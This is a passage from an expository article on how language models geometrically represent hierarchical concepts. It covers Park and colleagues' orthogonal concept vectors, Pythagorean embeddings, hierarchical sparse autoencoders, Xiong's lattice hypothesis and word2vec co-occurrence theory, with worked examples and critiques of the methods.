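The kinds of animal, such as *mammal*, *bird*, *fish* and *reptile*, are the values of a category. Park and colleagues represent a category by the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of its values. This shape is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid.

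By itself, this definition also gives a polytope to an arbitrary set like *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*. But for categories in which a model can set the probabilities of the values freely, Park and colleagues prove that the vectors for *k* values form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in *k* − 1 dimensions. If the vectors for *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* lay on one line, no movement along it could make *fish* more likely without also changing the odds of *mammal* against *bird*. If they form a triangle, moving towards the *fish* corner at a right angle to the opposite side makes *fish* more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. By the same argument, four values form a pyramid with a triangular base.

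Park and colleagues needed familiar categories to draw these shapes for Gemma 2B, but WordNet's concepts under *animal* include *chordate*, *young* and *domestic animal*. They instead had ChatGPT-4 list animal and plant words, checked the lists by hand and divided the animals into six groups, including mammals, birds and fish. When they projected the vocabulary onto the space spanned by the concept vectors, the words in each group clustered near that group's corner. The triangle of *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* was perpendicular to the *animal* vector.

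### Estimating the vectors

Park and colleagues can't read a concept vector directly from a model, so they estimate it from the words that belong to the concept. They first whiten the unembedding vectors to approximate the coordinates that the theorem requires. Subtracting the vocabulary's mean vector also approximates the right origin, because most words don't belong to any given concept and should have a dot product near zero with its vector.

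The word set for a synset contains all the words in the synset and in every synset below it. Park and colleagues add plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and they keep only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This leaves 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. If a parent has only one child, they merge the two, and if a child has several parents, they use only one of the parents.

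The estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates groups of points. For a concept *w*, let E[*g*_w] be the average of its words' vectors and Cov(*g*_w) their covariance matrix, which describes how the words vary around that average. The estimate is

$$\ell_w=\big(\tilde g_w\cdot \mathrm{E}[g_w]\big)\,\tilde g_w,\qquad \tilde g_w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathrm{E}[g_w]}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathrm{E}[g_w]\rVert}$$

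where † marks a pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that also works for matrices that have none. The formula starts from the average and turns it away from directions in which the words disagree. If the average is (1, 1) and the words have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate but only 1 in the second, the estimate is (0.29, 1.18). Park and colleagues also tried the plain average, but the words then scattered more widely along the resulting vector.

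A synset of 50 words is far too small to determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the measured covariances towards a simpler pattern. As with a probe, the resulting vector could still fit those words by chance, so it needs testing on words that weren't used to estimate it.

### Results on Gemma and LLaMA

Park and colleagues fitted each synset's concept vector to a random 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. For each word, they computed the dot product with the concept vector and divided it by the vector's squared norm. Under the theory, the result should be 1 for members of the synset and 0 for other words. The training words average exactly 1 because the formula sets the vector's length to ensure this, so their average is not evidence for the theory. For most noun synsets, the held-out words also averaged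 near 1, while random words averaged near 0, so a vector fitted to some of a concept's words usually picks out its other words too. With shuffled unembedding vectors, the held-out words averaged about 0.

The cosine between a parent's vector and the increment to its child was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the second theorem predicts. Successive increments were also close to perpendicular. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Park and colleagues also ran controls to check whether high dimension or their estimation method could produce these right angles regardless of the words' meanings.

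Park and colleagues also compared the whole hierarchy at once, using one heatmap of how close each pair of noun synsets is in WordNet and another of the cosines between their concept vectors. The two show similar patterns, with high cosines among relatives, including siblings. Park and colleagues attribute the sibling cosines to a shared component, since the vectors for *bird* and *mammal* both contain the vector for *animal*. But a shared component doesn't guarantee a high cosine. In the toy vocabulary, *bird* is (1, 1) and *fish* is (1, −1), so both contain *animal*, yet their cosine is 0 because their increments point in opposite directions. The high sibling cosines in Gemma therefore give us information about the increments that the theorem doesn't.

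To check that a vector changes its own concept and nothing else, Park and colleagues added the difference between two parent concepts, scaled to length 1, and computed how much the logit differences between pairs of words changed. They report three cases:

| Vector added | Change between the parents' words | Choice between two subordinate concepts | Change between their words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *plant* to *animal* | 5.13 ± 1.17 | *mammal* or *reptile* | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
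| *fluid* to *solid* | 9.83 ± 1.11 | *crystal* or *food* | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| *scientist* to *contestant* | 14.42 ± 0.95 | *athlete* or *player* | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs of words. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is almost zero, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for an individual pair often rise or fall by a factor of three or more. The definition requires the odds to stay the same for every pair, so the vectors satisfy it only on average.

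This test is also less of an intervention than it sounds. The change in a logit difference is the dot product of the added vector with *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀), whatever the text, so Park and colleagues could compute the whole table from the final layer's fixed vectors without running the model on any text. They also fitted the added vectors to all of the words, including those used in the test. This already favors a large change between parents and a small one between their children, because the estimator is designed to find a direction that separates members from other words and keeps the members close together. The held-out projections are much better evidence.

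Logit differences can also be a poor guide to probabilities. In the toy vocabulary, suppose *owl*, *trout* and *oak* each start with a probability of one third. Adding the increment from *animal* to *bird* changes their logits by 1, −1 and 0. The average logit of the two animals stays the same, but the probability that the next word is an animal rises from 67% to 76%, because exponentiating the logits raises *owl*'s weight more than it lowers *trout*'s.

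Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the earlier tests in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Three of them also worked on those tests. They argue that two activations should count as close when they lead to similar predictions, and that flat geometry can't fully capture this kind of closeness. In their experiments on Gemma-3-4B, adding a vector in the ordinary way often moved probability to unrelated words, and an alternative that follows the geometry of the predictions did so less. They tested contrasts such as English to French rather than taxonomies, and the geometry they propose isn't the hyperbolic space of Poincaré embeddings. Their results are compatible with right angles between concept vectors, but they weaken the claim that adding such a vector changes only one concept.

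### A tree that fits flat space exactly

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, give a simple construction for a flat embedding whose squared distances match a tree exactly. They call it a Pythagorean embedding. They were trying to explain why a distance probe for the grammatical trees of sentences worked with squared distances, but the construction works for any tree. Put the root at the origin, give every link its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place each node at the sum of the links that lead down to it. The seven-node tree of organisms has six links, so it needs six unit vectors, e₁ to e₆:

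| Node | Position | Squared norm | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | e₁ | 1 | 1 |
| animal | e₂ | 1 | 1 |
| flower | e₁ + e₃ | 2 | 2 |
| tree | e₁ + e₄ | 2 | 2 |
| bird | e₂ + e₅ | 2 | 2 |
| fish | e₂ + e₆ | 2 | 2 |

The difference between *bird* and *tree* is e₂ + e₅ − e₁ − e₄. These four perpendicular steps each have length 1, so the squared length is 4, which is the distance between the two concepts in the hierarchy. For *bird* and *fish*, the shared e₂ cancels and leaves e₅ − e₆, with a squared length of 2. A concept's squared norm likewise equals its depth, because each step from the root adds 1. The positions therefore contain both distance and depth, which together determine which concept is above which.

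Coenen and colleagues also prove that no power below 2 works for every tree. If distances raised to the power 1.5 had to equal distances in the tree, a parent's children would each be 1 away from it, and any two children would be 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, apart. Four children can be that far apart, but five can all be at most about 1.58 from one another, even when spread evenly around the parent, so the embedding fails.

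An exact Pythagorean embedding needs one dimension per link, or more than 82,000 for WordNet's nouns. Coenen and colleagues point out that random steps work almost as well in high-dimensional space because they are nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical error in a squared distance is about 3%. This small error supports their suggestion to use these embeddings as an alternative to hyperbolic ones, at least for a model with thousands of dimensions.

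Park and colleagues derive a weaker structure than a Pythagorean embedding. Each increment is perpendicular to the parent's vector and to the increments above it on the same branch, but siblings' increments need not be perpendicular to each other, and increments need not all have the same length. In the toy vocabulary, the increments to *bird* and *fish* are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposite. Each child is at distance 1 from *animal*, but the squared distance between them is 4 instead of the 2 that a Pythagorean embedding would give.

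The weaker structure also needs far fewer dimensions. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, make each increment perpendicular to its parent and arrange siblings as a regular simplex, and show that a tree with *L* levels of branching and *b* children per node then needs at least *L* + *b* − 1 dimensions. The seven-node tree therefore needs three dimensions instead of six. For example, we can put *organism* at (1, 0, 0), *plant* and *animal* at (1, ±1, 0), and their children one unit up or down in the third coordinate. If *flower* and *bird* both go up, the squared distance between them is 4, while the squared distance between *tree* and *bird* is 8, even though both pairs are four links apart in the taxonomy. Parents and increments can thus be perpendicular throughout the tree when distances between branches don't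 match it, so Park and colleagues' results don't establish that the model preserves tree distance.

### Other layers and longer names

The theory applies to a model's last step, where the model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding vectors, and the argument for whitening depends on that step too. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Their method also needs concepts whose members are single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) object in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that it therefore can't handle a case like "Babe Ruth is a baseball player".

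Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond the last layer. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between child and parent vectors, across layers and WordNet pairs, and an average of about 0 between the parent and the increment (the child vector minus the parent vector). In a right triangle with these proportions, the increment is almost as long as the parent vector, at 69% and 72% of the child's length respectively. But an average cosine near zero could also come from positive and negative values that cancel out.

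The theorems also assume that concept vectors exist. They show which angles the vectors must have, but they don't explain why training should produce them. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma 2B and found that the increments were close to but not exactly perpendicular, which they attribute to word statistics.

### Building the hierarchy into a dictionary of features

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find out what a model's activations represent. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many versions compare the activation with all the features in one step, which works best if the features are nearly perpendicular. But the vectors for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* are far from perpendicular because they share a large component. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for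 the *animal* vector and the increments from *animal* to *mammal* and from *mammal* to *bird*, because these should be easier to separate.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, put this into practice on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of refinements, which the autoencoder uses only when the general feature is active. *Corgi* then becomes *dog* plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Their autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard one with the same number of general features. The hierarchies it learned are not always taxonomies, since one has "Stanford" under "Bay Area". The design doesn't force refinements to be perpendicular to their parent, so its success isn't evidence that they are perpendicular.

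*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) builds in perpendicularity more directly. It calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if features from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while features on the same level need not be. Costa and colleagues present this condition as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but the two match only if the features below the top level are increments, because a child's full concept vector is not perpendicular to its parent's. The condition also covers features on unrelated branches, which Park and colleagues' theorem about parents and increments does not.

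Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Find the feature that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
3. Find the feature that best matches what is left, and repeat.

If an activation is 3 times an *animal* feature plus 2 times a perpendicular *bird* increment, the first round subtracts the *animal* part and the second finds the *bird* increment. After each subtraction, the remainder is exactly perpendicular to the feature just used. Costa and colleagues found that the remainder was often nearly perpendicular to the earlier features too.

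They tested matching pursuit on artificial data with 20 known features. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Two standard autoencoders mixed the parent's direction into the children's features, a fault known as feature absorption. A third type, trained to learn general features before specific ones, sometimes avoided this but introduced false negative correlations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered the dictionary when the correlation between siblings was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the correlations, and at 0.9 it still separated parents from children but lost the similarity between siblings.

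Costa and colleagues generated these data with the same perpendicular levels that their method favors, so the test shows that the method can find such a structure where it exists, but not that language models have one. Most of their tests on real activations used image models or models that combine images and text, where matching pursuit rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of features. Their only test on a pure language model used a four-layer network with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In that test, matching pursuit combined features that overlapped less than those combined by standard autoencoders, but Costa and colleagues did not check whether the features it combined corresponded to parents and children in a taxonomy.

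## The case for concepts as regions bounded by attributes

Park and colleagues define *bird* by the set of tokens that name birds. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that such a set leaves out what birds have in common, such as having feathers and laying eggs. In Xiong's account, each attribute has a direction in the model's vector space and a threshold along that direction. A concept is the region where vectors pass the thresholds for all of that concept's attributes.

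*Bird of prey* has all the attributes of *bird* plus others, such as hunting, so its region lies inside the region for *bird*. Containment thus represents the is-a relation, which also holds in only one direction. A region can lie inside several others, so *bird of prey* can be both a kind of *bird* and a kind of *predator*.

### Formal concept analysis

Xiong takes this idea of a concept from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that dates from the early 1980s. It starts from a table of objects and attributes, such as this one:

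| | Flies | Hunts | Lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove | yes | no | no |
| eagle | yes | yes | no |
| wolf | no | yes | no |
| pike | no | yes | yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes are all those that the objects share, and the objects are all those that have every attribute in the set. The eagle and the wolf alone don't form a concept, because the only attribute they share is hunting, and the pike hunts too.

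To find every concept, we take each possible set of attributes, collect the animals that have all of them, and add any further attributes that those animals share. Living in water, for example, picks out only the pike, which also hunts, so hunting joins the set. The eight sets of attributes lead to six concepts:

| Concept | Attributes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| any animal | none | dove, eagle, wolf, pike |
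| flier | flies | dove, eagle |
| hunter | hunts | eagle, wolf, pike |
| flying hunter | flies, hunts | eagle |
| aquatic hunter | hunts, lives in water | pike |
| empty concept | all three | none |

One concept is below another if its animals are a subset of the other's or, equivalently, if it has all of the other's attributes. This ordering is a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a meet and a join. It isn't a tree, because *flying hunter* is below both *flier* and *hunter*. The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both, and it contains the animals they share. The meet of *flier* and *hunter* is *flying hunter*. The join is the most specific concept above both, and it is defined by the attributes they share. The join of *flying hunter* and *aquatic hunter* is *hunter*, which also includes the wolf, an animal in neither of the two.

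Formal concepts don't need names. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) give the example of birds that swim and hunt, for which English has no common word. They applied formal concept analysis to BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They gave it templates about which animals can do what, or which languages are official where, and turned its probabilities into tables. One resulting concept covered regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. The tables came from BERT's predictions, so they don't show how its vectors are arranged.

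### From attributes to regions

Xiong's later hypothesis is about the vectors themselves. Object *g* has attribute *m* if

$$v_g\cdot \ell_m\ge\tau_m$$

where *v*_g is the object's vector, ℓ_m the direction of the attribute and τ_m its threshold. Suppose the first coordinate measures flying and the second measures hunting, both with a threshold of 1. If the dove is at (2, 0), the eagle at (2, 2) and the wolf at (0, 2), only the eagle passes both thresholds. The region for *flying hunter* is the corner where the regions for *flier* and *hunter* overlap.

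Xiong proves that directions and thresholds of this kind always produce a lattice. Any directions and thresholds would, including random ones, because they turn the vectors into a yes-or-no table and every such table has a lattice. Xiong notes in the proof that once the table is fixed, the rest is a standard result. If we exchanged the dove's vector with the wolf's, we would still get a lattice, but it would classify doves as hunting and wolves as flying. The theorem is therefore no evidence about language models. The case for the hypothesis depends on whether the directions match real attributes and the resulting order matches WordNet.

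### Order embeddings and boxes

Researchers had used regions to store taxonomies well before this. In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) gave each concept a vector of non-negative numbers and put *bird* below *animal* if every coordinate of *bird* was at least as large as the matching coordinate of *animal*. The region for *animal* is then all the points whose coordinates are each at least as large as its own. They trained 50-dimensional vectors on WordNet and tested them on 4,000 held-out is-a pairs, along with false pairs made by replacing one concept at random. The vectors classified 90.6% of the pairs correctly. When they replaced the one-way comparison with cosine, accuracy fell to 84.2%, below the 88.2% they got by chaining the known is-a links without any vectors.

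Any two of these regions overlap, because a point with large enough coordinates lies in both. *Dog* and *plant* therefore can't be disjoint. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) solved this by giving each concept an upper limit as well as a lower one in every coordinate, which makes the region a box. The meet of two concepts is the overlap of their boxes, and the join is the smallest box that encloses both. Volumes represent probabilities. If the box for *bird* fills a quarter of the box for *animal*, the probability that a bird is an animal is 1 and the probability that an animal is a bird is 0.25. The boxes classified 92.2% of the WordNet pairs correctly. *TaxoBell* (2026) still uses boxes to add new terms to taxonomies.

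Xiong's regions have the same limitation as order embeddings. If no attribute direction is a linear combination of the others, some point passes all the thresholds, so the regions of any two concepts overlap. Two concepts count as disjoint only when no actual object lies in the overlap.

Vendrov et al., Vilnis et al. and Ganea et al. (with entailment cones) all trained their vectors on the hierarchy itself, so their results aren't evidence about language models.

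### A score that depends on direction

Trained vectors rarely pass or fail thresholds cleanly, so Xiong replaces strict containment with a graded score. Each concept gets a profile, which lists its projection π(*m*) on every attribute direction and has a total length of 1. The degree to which *A* is a kind of *B* is

$$\text{Inclusion}(A\sqsubseteq B)=\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}$$

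Here φ(*x*) = log(1 + eˣ) and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor σ measures how well *A* satisfies an attribute, and φ gives more weight to attributes typical of *B*. An eagle should satisfy every attribute typical of birds, but the reverse need not hold.

For example, suppose the only attributes are flying and hunting, and the profiles are (0.71, 0.71) for *eagle* and (1, 0) for *bird*. The score is 0.67 for "an eagle is a bird" but 0.62 for "a bird is an eagle". The cosine is 0.71 in both directions, because the order of two vectors doesn't affect their dot product.

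The difference shrinks when there are many attributes. With 100, a profile of length 1 has entries of about 0.1, so the formula gives every pair a score between about 0.47 and 0.53, and an attribute typical of *B* counts only about 7% more than one on which *B* is neutral. Such scores can still rank pairs, but turning them into yes-or-no answers requires a precise cut-off, which Xiong doesn't report.

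### Tests on five parts of WordNet

Xiong tested the hypothesis on LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, three open models of similar size. The concepts came from five domains of WordNet: 7,342 animals, 7,704 plants, 2,506 foods, 1,009 events and 2,802 concepts related to cognition. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose between 60 and 184 attributes for each domain and decide which concepts have them. The animal attributes include laying eggs and hunting other animals.

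Each concept's vector is the average of the model's last-layer activations over the one or more tokens of its name and over its synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". Xiong used linear discriminant analysis to fit a direction for each attribute from the concepts that have it and those that don't, and set the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the method finds). The scores in brackets are for a simpler baseline that uses only average vectors.

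| | Animals | Plants | Foods | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, LLaMA | 82.5 (63.7) | 82.4 (63.3) | 80.1 (68.1) | 71.5 (63.9) | 75.0 (68.4) |
| Attributes, Gemma | 83.2 (50.1) | 83.2 (51.3) | 80.0 (51.2) | 71.4 (52.2) | 75.4 (56.3) |
| Attributes, Mistral | 81.8 (62.0) | 81.7 (61.4) | 78.2 (62.1) | 69.7 (56.5) | 74.1 (63.3) |
| Is-a pairs, LLaMA | 77.1 (66.7) | 70.4 (63.8) | 75.4 (55.7) | 68.3 (59.1) | 69.6 (56.8) |
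| Is-a pairs, Gemma | 75.1 (63.4) | 71.4 (60.9) | 75.6 (50.6) | 65.6 (55.6) | 66.4 (53.4) |
| Is-a pairs, Mistral | 72.1 (64.9) | 57.1 (60.5) | 62.0 (54.8) | 61.8 (55.0) | 61.1 (52.6) |

Random baselines scored 45 to 50 on attributes and 33 to 51 on is-a pairs. Xiong's method beat the simpler baseline everywhere except on Mistral's is-a pairs for plants.

The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so a mistake that language models share would count as a success. Xiong and Staab had earlier used human labels, in a table of 25 animal behaviors put together by hand. Using BERT's probabilities to assign animals to the concepts in that table gave an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for a baseline that used distances between BERT's vectors, but both methods scored 0.39 on mean average precision.

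Because the directions are fitted to labels, they could also overfit. LLaMA3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a flat boundary can generally split 1,009 events into any two groups, even random ones. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't say how the data were split. The event scores of about 71 are far from perfect, which suggests that overfitting wasn't extreme. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would test this more directly, but Xiong doesn't report doing so.

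The is-a test takes its correct answers from WordNet, a more independent standard. But GPT-4o already encodes facts such as "a beagle is a dog", and its labels probably reflect them, so directions fitted to those labels could bring in part of the hierarchy from outside the tested model. It would help to know how well GPT-4o's table alone predicts the is-a pairs. Xiong also doesn't say which pairs served as negative examples. If they were random, a symmetric measure of similarity could do well too. Reversed pairs such as "a bird is an owl" would test the claim about direction.

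### Meet, join and model size

For meet and join, Xiong sampled from each domain 200 pairs of concepts with a common ancestor and a common descendant, and ranked the possible answers. The correct answers ranked higher on average than with either baseline, especially for animals, plants and foods.

This is a weak test of the lattice because WordNet is nearly a tree. The animal data have 7,473 is-a links, only 132 more than a tree with the same number of concepts. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one is above the other, and their meet is then the lower concept. Nested pairs like these probably made up most of the sample, unless Xiong excluded them.

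The formulas also conflict with the definitions. To build the profile of a meet, Xiong takes the smaller of the two concepts' projections on each attribute, and the larger for a join. But a member of the meet must have the attributes of both concepts. If *flier* is (1, 0) and *hunter* is (0, 1), taking the smaller values gives (0, 0), which requires neither flying nor hunting.

Xiong's examples look better for joins than for meets. The join of *dog* and *wolf* returns *predator*, *animal* and *canine* among its top terms, which are reasonable generalizations. The meet of *horse* and *zebra* returns *pony*, *stallion* and *foal*. None of these is a kind of zebra, and they look more like words close to *horse*.

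Xiong suggests that events and cognition score lower because their attributes are harder to perceive than shape or movement. The number of concepts can't fully explain the gap, since foods score higher than cognition despite having fewer concepts. When Xiong compared LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, scores rose only modestly with size for animals, plants and foods but much more for events and cognition. Xiong concludes that larger models devote more capacity to abstract concepts. But larger models also have vectors with more dimensions, which makes it easier to separate any two groups with a flat boundary, particularly when there are few examples, as there are for events.

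### Regions found without labels

Sparse autoencoders can test the idea without labeled attributes. In the simplest design, a feature is active when an activation passes a threshold along some direction, like one of Xiong's attributes, but the direction is learned without labels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, applied formal concept analysis to 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they looked for the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. When this broader feature was fairly specific (active on under 1% of all tokens), 70% of the pairs were is-a pairs, such as *Reuters* and *CNN* under *news media*. But 87% of the narrower features fell under a broader one that wasn't specific, and features for weekdays often lay outside the region for *time*.

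Some concepts may not fit this kind of region. If two points pass a set of thresholds, every point on the line between them passes too, so thresholds can't isolate a concept whose members surround non-members. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding more thresholds doesn't remove this limit. Xiong also acknowledges that cyclic concepts such as the months of the year may not fit. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of region, a cluster with a center and its own pattern of variation. Its method finds such clusters in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B without labels, and often steers the models' output better than sparse autoencoders do.

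Containment can also appear where there is no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane, none of which was a subcategory of another. The regions learned for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of the neighboring outer clusters, while the regions for outer clusters covered only 70% to 73% of the neighboring inner ones. The inner clusters therefore looked like more general concepts only because of their position.

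## The case that word co-occurrence produces the geometry

Nava and Wyart explain the hierarchical shape through word co-occurrence, without assuming anything specific to hierarchies. Some simple methods build word vectors using only counts of how often words appear near each other. Since words that are close in WordNet tend to appear together, these vectors should reflect the hierarchy, and a language model trained on similar text may have learned the same structure from these co-occurrences.

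The geometry has been worked out for word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a fixed vector for each word from its neighbors in text. Word2vec is simple enough to analyze mathematically because it has no layers and doesn't adjust a word's vector to its context.

### From counts to vectors

During training, word2vec learns to tell real pairs of neighboring words from pairs whose second word is random. It scores a pair by the dot product of a vector for the word and a vector for its neighbor. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot product is best for a word *w* and a neighbor *c*:

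$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}-\log k$$

Here *k* is the number of random pairs for each real one. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance.

For example, suppose a text has a million pairs, of which 1,000 have *owl* as the word and 2,000 have *bird* as the neighbor. *Owl* and *bird* would form 2 pairs by chance. If they form 20, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.30. With *k* = 5, the pair turns up about 10 times among the random pairs, so the odds that a given *owl*–*bird* pair is real are 20 to 10. The best dot product is the logarithm of these odds, 0.69, which equals 2.30 − log 5.

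This result assumes that training can set every dot product independently, which may take about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. With so few dimensions, training can only approximate the values the formula gives, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation results.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the compromise for a close approximation of word2vec. They simplified the training loss, chose convenient weights for the word pairs and used one vector per word for both roles. Training then amounts to making the dot product of each pair of word vectors as close as possible to an entry of this matrix:

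$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

P_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. An entry is 0 if two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and −2 if they never appear together. It can't exceed 2. The entry for *owl* and *bird*, whose ratio is 10, is 1.64. When the ratio is close to 1, the entry is almost equal to the PMI.

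The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word. Multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For vectors with *d* dimensions, we keep the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. When Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on Wikipedia, the vectors acquired these directions roughly one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The first three corresponded to biography, government and geography.

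The approximation is good. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", word2vec scored 68.0% and vectors computed directly from M* scored 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from the PMI matrix scored only 8.4%. Nava and Wyart also compute their "word2vec" vectors directly from M* instead of training them.

### How co-occurrence falls with tree distance

To connect the matrix to WordNet, Nava and Wyart assume that M* depends only on the number of links between two concepts. They estimated this dependence from the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They deleted every word that isn't a WordNet noun and counted pairs up to 16 positions apart in the remaining text, giving nearer pairs more weight. For each distance from 0 to 6 links, they then averaged M* over a sample of 5,000 pairs. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the formula

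$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

We can convert the fitted values back into ratios to chance:

| Links apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(d) | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio to chance | 120 | 1.80 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The value at distance 0 is high because texts repeat their words. A parent and child appear together about 80% more often than by chance, but words four links apart do so only about 1% more often. Most of the information about the hierarchy is therefore in pairs one or two links apart.

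M* fell with distance even when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose common ancestors were at the same depth. Without this restriction, depth alone might explain the decline, because close pairs tend to have a more specific common ancestor.

### The two theorems on the seven-node tree

The theorems apply to a tree in which every concept above the bottom level has exactly two children, like the seven-node tree of organisms. The first theorem shows that the eigenvectors can always be chosen so that each is one of two kinds. One kind varies only with depth, so *plant* and *animal* have the same number. The other has opposite numbers on the two subtrees below a single concept and zeros everywhere else.

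The contrast between *flower* and *tree* shows why. It assigns 1 to *flower*, −1 to *tree* and 0 to every other concept. Multiplying it by the matrix gives each concept a new number, f(its distance from *flower*) − f(its distance from *tree*). *Plant*, *organism* and all the animals are as far from *flower* as from *tree*, so their new numbers are 0. *Flower* gets f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 and *tree* gets −1.80. The matrix multiplies every number in the contrast by 1.80, so the contrast is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The contrast between *bird* and *fish* has the same eigenvalue.

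The contrast between plants and animals is a little more complicated because it covers two levels. One part contrasts *plant* with *animal*, and the other contrasts *flower* and *tree* with *bird* and *fish*. After scaling both parts to length 1, we can describe how the matrix acts on them with a two-by-two block:

$$\begin{pmatrix} f(0)-f(2) & \sqrt2\,(f(1)-f(3))\\ \sqrt2\,(f(1)-f(3)) & f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.80&0.74\\0.74&2.11\end{pmatrix}$$

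Its eigenvalues are 2.71 and 1.20. In the eigenvector for 2.71, all the plants have one sign and all the animals have the other. These are the five strongest eigenvectors of the whole tree:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
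| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1.73 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The second theorem gives the order of the eigenvectors. If f is positive, the strongest eigenvector varies only with depth and has the same sign everywhere. Among the contrasts, the broadest comes first, because the block for a taller subtree contains the block for a shorter one in its top left corner, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. Here that corner is 1.80, the eigenvalue of the *flower*–*tree* contrast. If we add another level to the tree, the top contrast has an eigenvalue of 3.36, the two below it have 2.71 each and the four below those have 1.80 each.

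This ordering would hold even if co-occurrence didn't fall with distance. The fall guarantees that the strongest contrast below each concept gives all the concepts on one side the same sign. Nava and Wyart extend the results to trees with more than two children per concept, as long as the branching is regular.

### What kind of geometry this is

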